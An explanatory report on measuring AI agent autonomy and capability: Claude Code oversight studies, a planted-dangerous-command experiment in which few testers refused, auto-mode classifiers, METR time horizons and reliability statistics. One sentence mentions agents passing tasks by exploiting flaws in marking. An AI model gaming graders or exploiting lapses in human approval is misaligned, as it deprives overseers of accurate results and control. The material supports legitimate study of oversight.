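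Anthropic couldn't time turns for the public API, so it had Claude read each tool call in its context and score the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of tool calls | Average autonomy | Average risk |
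|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The table shows that autonomy and danger do not always rise together. For example, an agent may send a meeting reminder without anyone asking, but sending it takes very little judgement and does very little harm.

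Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, so Claude could take account of things the researchers hadn't anticipated. But nobody can say exactly what separates a 7 from an 8, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another. The averages have the same weakness as averages of autonomy levels. Claude also couldn't always tell whether an action was real, and some of the trades may have been simulations.

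Claude also judged whether a human was involved in each tool call, and found some involvement in 73 per cent of them. The share was 87 per cent on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In a sample that researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This happened because a transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing the work. If an agent moderates comments on a website, for instance, the people who wrote the comments aren't supervising the agent.

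Errors in one direction don't cancel out. If a tenth of the calls that Claude classed as involving a human actually had none, the true share would be about 66 per cent instead of 73. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. The true figures could still be higher, because a customer's staff could review the agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't observe.

A share of tool calls also can't be read as a share of agents, because an agent that edits 200 files makes a hundred times as many calls as one that sends two emails. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where long sequences of edits are normal.

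### Later studies of coding agents

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check on the Claude Code figures. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and compared only the Claude Code sessions with Anthropic's figures.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
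| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5 to 9 per cent, depending on experience | 4.5 per cent |
| Questions from Claude | More frequent than interruptions | About 3 per cent of turns, less frequent than interruptions |

The two studies agree that most turns are very short and a few are very long. They disagree on whether Claude stops itself more often than people stop it. Anthropic regards Claude's questions as an important form of oversight, and found that Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found so few questions that they think agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. The developers they studied are early adopters who chose to publish their work, and the two studies cover different periods, so the disagreement may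 partly reflect who was using Claude Code and when.

Baumann and colleagues also counted how often users pushed back after a turn had finished, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. Users did so in 45.7 per cent of turns, about ten times the rate of interruptions. A measure that covers only interruptions would therefore miss most of the correcting users do.

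Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures autonomy by who makes the decisions rather than by time. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This approach is close to the profile by Porter and colleagues, which separates setting goals from choosing the next step. The percentages depend on what the model counted as a meaningful decision, and they give the choice of a file name as much weight as the choice of a database if the model listed both.

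The same study found that Claude took an average of around 10 actions after each prompt. The average was about 8 in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made most of the planning decisions. It was 12 for experts in the subject and 5 for novices. This count is a better measure than turn length because a model's speed doesn't directly affect it. But an agent can do the same job in a few large steps or many small ones, so the count can also change when autonomy doesn't.

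OpenAI has published figures for its own agent, Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the time that each user's agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running in parallel around the clock. Use was much lighter in other organisations, where about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

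These totals measure how much work people delegate, and only indirectly how independently the agents do it. Twelve agents that each run for ten minutes and then ask a question produce the same two-hour total as one agent that runs for two hours without interruption. Johnston and colleagues also include gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so an agent might count as active even while it waits 20 minutes for someone to approve a command, which is when it is least autonomous.

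### Interventions per hour and disengagements per mile

A simpler approach is to count how often people step in and divide by the amount of work. Companies that test self-driving cars often report disengagements per mile. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes it. For software agents the equivalent might be interventions per hour, per session or per action.

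Measuring interventions per hour can give a different result from measuring them per action. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in half an hour and its user intervenes three times. That is six interventions per hour, or one per 20 actions. If a faster model takes the same 60 actions in 12 minutes and the user again intervenes three times, the hourly rate rises to 15 while the rate per action stays the same.

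Counting miles also has a problem, because some miles are much harder to drive than others. A hypothetical car needs one disengagement per 1,000 miles on motorways and one per 50 miles in cities. In its first year it drives 1,000 motorway miles and 100 city miles, with three disengagements, or one per 367 miles. In its second year it drives 2,000 motorway miles and 50 city miles, again with three disengagements, or one per 683 miles. The figure nearly doubles because the car drove a larger share of its miles on motorways, even though the car hasn't improved.

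Users also intervene for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they thought Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, they had enough help to continue alone. A lower interruption rate could therefore mean fewer mistakes, a faster product or more patient users.

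### When the rate falls because nobody is looking

The number of interventions depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. Leaving aside needless ones, it is roughly

interventions = occasions that call for one × share of them that the supervisor catches

Either factor can bring the number down, and the count alone doesn't show which one did.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the second factor. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and approve or refuse its commands. At some point in each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier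 requests.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 such commands in the first hour of a shift and 100 in the last. At those rates, its supervisors would intervene 17 times in the first hour and 5 times in the last, so the number of dangerous commands that got through would rise from 83 to 95. A manager who tracked interventions per hour would see a fall of about 70 per cent and might wrongly conclude that the agent now needed less supervision.

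The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a developer who could lose a real database. Anthropic also used the experiment to argue for replacing manual approval. But the pattern fits earlier research on browser warnings and other security messages. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises that research, which found that seeing the same kind of warning repeatedly can make people pay less attention to it.

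Anthropic adds that real users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users review the requests carefully, since 97 per cent of the commands could be harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them, though probably not every command.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. If staff caught half of the problems in August but only about 31 per cent in December, that would explain the fall without any improvement in Claude. Anthropic also found that Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes real improvement the more likely explanation. But Claude graded those results too, so an independent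 measure would help.

A shop could test its clerk's attention by planting mistakes. If the manager slips 50 wrong refunds into the queue and the clerk catches 5, the clerk's detection rate is about 10 per cent. Four interventions on real errors in the same week would then suggest about 40 real errors in total. This estimate is rough with numbers this small, and it assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, but it is still far more informative than the number of interventions alone.

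### Judging a machine from the outside

People without access to a system, such as someone who encounters an unfamiliar drone, cannot examine its code or usage logs. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes estimating autonomy from what an observer can record, partly for military uses.

Earlier measures need inside information. Pittman lists one by Meakin (2021) that counts the changes a machine makes to its surroundings, subtracts its interactions with its supervisor, and divides the result by the number of changes. A machine that makes 200 changes with 10 interactions scores (200 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.95. An outside observer might be able to count the changes but usually can't count the supervisor's radio messages.

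Pittman's alternative compares the machine with a human doing the same task. The observer first needs a table of human actions, such as the turns a driver makes. Each action becomes a symbol, so a stretch of driving becomes a string of symbols. The score is the edit distance between the human's string and the machine's, which is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one into the other. A larger distance counts as greater autonomy.

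For example, let S mean driving straight, L a left turn and R a right turn. If a human drives S-L-S-R and the machine drives S-R-S-L, two substitutions turn one string into the other, so the distance is 2. Pittman assigns scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2 of a five-level scale. A machine that drove exactly like the human would have a distance of 0 and be at level 1.

Here the proposal has a serious flaw, because how much a system's behavior differs from a human's doesn't show whether a human is controlling it. A driverless taxi that had learned to drive just like a careful human would get the lowest level, while a remote-controlled car with a clumsy operator could get the highest, even though a person chose every turn. Edit distances also tend to grow with the length of the recording, and Pittman doesn't explain how to keep the scores of long recordings within the scale's maximum of 5.9.

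Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and hasn't tested it on a real machine. He notes that it depends on good sensors, that an adversary could manipulate its result, and that it works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent. Even with perfect sensors, an observer would need some way to detect the operator, because two cars can take the same route at the same speed when only one has a person at the controls.

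### Autonomy belongs to a deployment

Anthropic concludes from its usage records that the model, the user and the product together produce autonomy in a particular deployment (one system used by particular people with particular settings), so autonomy is not a fixed property of a model or system. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, treat autonomy as the developer's design decision. They are right about what a developer can offer or forbid, since users can't switch on automatic approval in a product that doesn't have it. But where a product leaves the choice to users, its design only limits how much autonomy they can give the system.

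Default settings have a strong influence within those limits. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight, although the makers of one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container. Claude Code's users departed from its defaults more often. When the product still asked for approval by default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. An inspector who read only the default settings would have rated all of these people's agents as closely supervised.

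Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans in "auto mode", unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones, approves actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode raises the agent's autonomy under the working definition, because a person no longer approves each action. It may also make the agent safer, since the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands in the experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent.

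The change also means that earlier and later rates can't be compared directly. In February, users had to choose to turn on automatic approval, so a rising share of users who did was some evidence of growing trust. Users who now run in auto mode may never have opened the settings. Anyone comparing the two periods has to record the default along with the rate, and preferably also the model, the kind of work and how experienced the users are.

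Two shops could use the same refund agent with its default settings, under which it asks a clerk before each payment. In one shop, the clerk opens each order and checks the photographs. In the other, the clerk has 300 requests waiting and clicks "approve" on all of them without checking them. The code and the number of approvals would be the same in both shops, but in the second the agent is in effect deciding who gets a refund.

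## Measuring how much a system can do without help

Capability here means what a system can do successfully without help. It differs from permission, which is what people allow the system to do without asking them. For example, an agent that in effect decides alone who gets a refund may still decide badly.

Records of how people use an AI system are a poor guide to what it can do alone. People tend to give it tasks they expect it to manage, and they step in when it goes wrong, so the records rarely show what would have happened without their help. To find out, a tester has to give the system a fixed set of tasks, let it work without intervening, and score the results.

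If an agent that handles payments is capable of more than its permissions allow, the clerk overseeing it spends time unnecessarily. If its permissions are too broad for its capabilities, it may pay the wrong people. Owners can lift restrictions quickly, so capability tests can also warn of what an agent might do with permissions it doesn't yet have. This is one reason AI companies' safety policies rely on such tests.

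### METR's latest results

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025 and published its newest results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

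In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". But no program can mark this kind of work, and Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

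METR has also begun to rely on small sets of very hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five such tasks before the model's release in September, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, a more specific question than how long a task the model can do.

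### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while an ordinary average would be 2.5.

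A task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated program is harder to divide, because each repair can reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR then runs the AI agent on every task six times without help, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce. Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking, and correct those scores.

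The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

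Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, which is a sixteenfold drop. Fifteen minutes doubles four times to reach four hours, so the odds halve with each doubling, and β is about 0.69. The formula fills in the rest:

| Time a human needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
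| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so METR's software finds the values of h and β that best fit all the successes and failures.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that β averaged roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope, the formula gives an 80% horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. This agrees with the roughly fivefold gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method.

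The result measures a model together with the software around it. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR changed its testing software in January 2026. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new.

### Too few long tasks

The January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take humans eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them and uses estimates for the rest. This matters much more now than it did when the best models failed at anything longer than an hour, as the widening intervals in the table show.

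| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first three rows date from January, before METR corrected a fitting mistake that affected its measurements. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human times for them are more often guesses than for shorter tasks.

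Mythos Preview's result was at the limit of what the suite could measure. Only five of the tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, so if a model went from always failing one of them to always passing it, its success rate at that length would rise by 20 percentage points. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The intervals for the last two models overlap almost entirely, so this evidence is not enough to say with confidence which has the longer horizon.

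More tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how such errors would affect the horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, so if four people try a task and only the two quickest finish, the two who failed don't affect its recorded length. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a horizon measured at 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37.

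Estimates of the growth rate vary much less than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long as it should be leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. The estimated growth rate is less steady when the tasks change. With the January suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent while the horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell.

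A scale in hours can still have uneven steps, even though hours look like a proper unit, which autonomy levels lack. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

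### Sixteen hours of difficulty, mostly in software

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The most common mistake is to think that the model can run alone for 16 hours, a reading METR rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. A much weaker agent might run for a week on simple work such as renaming files.

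The objection that the tasks are mostly software is harder to answer. METR agrees that most of them are, and that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a human can do in two hours. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For some kinds of work the measure may not apply at all. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28 per cent, because human time is then a poor guide to what is hard for an AI.

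METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can mark. Its original paper found much lower success on "messier" tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result, because no model in METR's paper succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messiest half. Those models are now well over a year old, so the 30 per cent figure is out of date, but what AI companies have since published about their own staff suggests that the gap between tidy and messy work remains.

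OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, a projection of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

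This is strong evidence against using a benchmark horizon to predict how long a job an office can safely hand over. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's longer horizons are converted from a general index of benchmark scores, and the conversion may explain some of the gap. METR also expects part of the gap, because the people it times are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day, and need longer than staff who already know the project. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors an hour or more.

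### When half is not enough

A refund agent that gets half its cases wrong would be useless without supervision. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50 per cent success rate can be very valuable if a person checks everything before it goes out, because the person keeps the good results and discards the rest. If the output goes straight to a customer, the reader considers this a disaster and puts the necessary rate somewhere between 95 and 99.9 per cent.

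METR reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to fail one time in five. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass because of marking errors, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

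The existing curve is also an unreliable guide to the 99% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the formula puts that horizon at about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under five minutes. Fithian found that human time barely predicts difficulty in that range, so the true figure could be quite different.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is a reasonable answer for forecasting, but a shopkeeper deciding today whether to stop checking refunds needs to know how long the horizon is now at the higher reliability, which the trend doesn't show.

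An agent with a 50 per cent success rate can also be consistent on individual tasks, always succeeding at some and always failing at others. In METR's tests, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent could recognise the tasks it was going to fail and ask for help with those, it would be far more useful than its average suggests. METR's test can't show whether it could do this, because the agent has nobody to ask for help.

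### Counting the help instead

Feng and colleagues, who devised the five user roles, propose a test that allows help. The evaluator first sets a standard, such as a success rate, and then finds the least user involvement the agent needs to meet it. Two agents that fail without help can get very different results, since one may need only an answer about the returns policy while the other may need someone to redo its work.

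The shop could test refund desk C, its language-model agent, in this way. The manager takes 200 old complaints, has two experienced clerks agree on the right outcome for each, and connects the agent to a copy of the payment system that pays nobody. The standard is 95 per cent correct. The agent then works through all 200 complaints three times, starting afresh each time and with more help on each round. The clerk who helps hasn't seen the agreed outcomes and answers only what the agent asks. The results might look like this:

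| Help allowed | Correct outcomes | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 (84%) | None |
| The agent may ask the clerk questions | 192 (96%) | 1 hour |
| The agent may ask, and the clerk approves each payment | 196 (98%) | 5 hours |

Desk C doesn't meet the standard when it works alone, but it does when it can ask questions. Requiring approval for every payment takes four more hours and prevents four more errors. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much the errors cost. If the standard were 97 per cent, the shop would have to require approval for every payment.

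The manager should also look at when the agent asked. Suppose it asked about 60 complaints, including 26 of the 32 that it had got wrong alone, and the clerk's answers put 24 of those 26 right. The other six of the 32 are more worrying because the agent got them wrong without asking, so making the clerk more available wouldn't have helped. Approval might catch some of them, but only mistaken payments, because wrongly refused customers would never reach the clerk's queue.

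Another reason to report the number of questions is that an agent could forward all 200 complaints to the clerk, copy the replies, and score as well as the clerk does. The manager would then have tested the clerk instead of the agent. Answering sixty questions in an hour is less work than handling 200 complaints, so the agent in this example did some of the work itself.

Two hundred complaints are rather few for this decision. With 192 correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92 to 98 per cent, so the agent may not meet the 95 per cent standard. If the agent kept getting 96 per cent right, the manager would need about 1,500 complaints to show that its true rate was above 95. With that many, the round with questions would alone take the clerk seven or eight hours. A second language model could answer the questions more cheaply, but the result would then depend on how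 closely its answers resembled a real clerk's.

The 98 per cent in the last row also assumes that a real clerk stays as attentive in daily work as in the test. If the clerk approves everything without reading it, the success rate drops back to 96 per cent. If the clerk also stops answering questions properly, it could fall to 84 per cent or lower.

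## How a wider decision space multiplies the tests needed

A tester can sometimes try every case a system could face. Suppose refund desk A, which follows written rules, receives ten yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether the item cost less than €100 and whether the customer has opened the box. Each fact doubles the number of possible cases, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At one test per second, testing them all takes about 17 minutes.

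Desk C, the language-model agent, receives the same ten facts but chooses its own steps. If it can take any of eight actions at each of ten steps, it has 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences for each case. Over all 1,024 cases that makes about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35,000 years at one per second. Small additions make a large difference:

| Change to desk C | Sequences per case | Growth |
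|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 billion | |
| A ninth action to choose from | 3.5 billion | 3.2 times |
| An eleventh step | 8.6 billion | 8 times |
| Both | 31 billion | 29 times |

The agent might produce these sequences, but a tester can't order it to produce a particular one and can only give it a case and see what it does. If desk C always did the same thing in the same circumstances, and nobody ever answered its letters, 1,024 runs would show everything it does. But customers do answer, and with just two possible replies after each step except the last, every case can unfold in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The tester then needs 1,024 × 512 = 524,288 runs. Real replies vary far more, and a language model may also choose differently when it gets the same case twice.

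### Billions to trillions of conditions

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) call this growth a "state-space explosion" in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. A state is a combination of the system's current inputs, memory contents, mission and available courses of action. Sparrow and colleagues consider the states of modern autonomous systems too numerous and varied for testers to try even a representative sample.

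They don't think this is true of every machine that makes decisions. Anti-lock brakes decide when to pump by comparing one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, and ordinary tests are good enough for that. Those tests start to fall short when engineers add sensors and let the software combine their readings to control steering, acceleration and braking together.

The Department of Defense estimates in its 2025 guidebook that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may encounter could easily number in the "billions to trillions of combinations". The guidebook doesn't show a calculation, but it lists ten factors for weather alone, from temperature to the angle of the sun, and adds terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates. Thirty factors with only two values each would give 1.07 billion combinations, and forty would give 1.1 trillion.

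The Department counts surroundings, whereas the figure for desk C is a count of actions. Ordinary and driverless lorries face the same weather, but the driver of an ordinary lorry notices ice and slows down, so testers can leave much of that problem to the driver. When the machine makes the decision instead, testers have to find out what it does on ice.

### What a clean sample can show

None of these counts is the number of tests a shop actually needs, because a tester can take a sample. If a share p of all runs fails, a randomly chosen run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a record with no failures would be a 5 per cent fluke:

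(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,000 fails. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the decision space, so it is as good for desk C, where 3,000 runs cover at most three billionths of the sequences, as for a much simpler system. Sparrow and colleagues make a stronger objection to sampling, that nobody knows which situations to sample from.

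*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means a clean record would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were above the bound. This isn't the same as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate such a probability, testers have to state what they believed before testing, for example that they were already 80 per cent confident of a rate below one in 1,000.

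Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Kaur (2026) gives the exact number as 29,956 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assessors of the protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B also used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system meets that target takes about 46,000 test demands without a failure. Tests of AI models are usually much smaller. The largest of eight safety test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect score on it can't rule out a failure rate of one in 800.

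A zero-failure test can also reject good systems. One that fails once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. A tester can allow some failures and estimate the rate instead, but this takes more runs. The large-sample formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives about 77,000 runs for this system, and even then the system would pass only about half the time.

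The bound limits the average failure rate, so it can hold even if one kind of case always goes wrong. If complaints about gifts make up one case in 2,000, desk C could mishandle all of them and still satisfy a limit of one in 1,000. Even with a looser limit of one failure in 100, a shop that wants a separate guarantee for each of the 1,024 cases needs 300 clean runs per case, or about 307,000 in total. The number of tests then depends on the number of cases again, which is why testers look for ways to choose a smaller set.

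### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses this calculation to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

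Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. The distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The same hundred cars could cover the 1.6 million miles in a month.

The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise it to roughly 435 million. Developers would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent. They would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the hundred cars, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if they are. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough, and that developers would also need simulations, pilot studies and other methods.

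On the same assumptions, a larger fleet of 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. Real mileage has grown quickly. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo's mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. But a fleet like that is already carrying passengers, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to let it do so. Most other operators publish little or no mileage data, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes.

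### When the tests don't resemble the work

The bound requires test runs that are a random sample of the work the system will do. A complete test doesn't, so once the shop has tried all 1,024 cases on desk A, it doesn't matter which of them become common at Christmas. Desk C is too varied to test completely, so the shop has to rely on a sample. This reliance is probably the most important effect of a wider decision space.

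Suppose desk C mishandles a fifth of the complaints about orders that arrived in two parcels. These complaints make up one in 1,000 of the old cases used in the test, so the overall failure rate in the test is one in 5,000, and a test of 3,000 runs has a 55 per cent chance of showing no failures. Then the shop opens a second warehouse, and complaints about split orders rise to one in 20. The agent has not changed, but its overall failure rate is now one in 100, ten times the limit of one in 1,000 that a test with no failures appeared to establish.

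Kaur argues that without an assumption that links test conditions to real use, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because every failure could lie in a region that the test almost never samples. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising for prompts designed as attacks, and Kaur accepts that they may be closer to what real attackers write.

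An agent's own actions make the mismatch worse. The shop's old complaint files contain customers' replies to clerks' letters. If desk C writes vaguer letters, customers will reply with questions that the clerks' letters never prompted, and a test that replays the old files won't include those questions. Customers may also learn that desk C pays anyone who mentions a damp parcel, and then more of them will mention one. The spam filter that only marks emails for a clerk has much less influence over what it receives next.

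The runs also have to be independent. Three thousand complaints of ten steps each count as 3,000 trials, not 30,000, because a mistake at step two affects the eight steps after it. Test writers also often produce many versions of one scenario, and a system that handles one version tends to handle the rest. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 25 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones.

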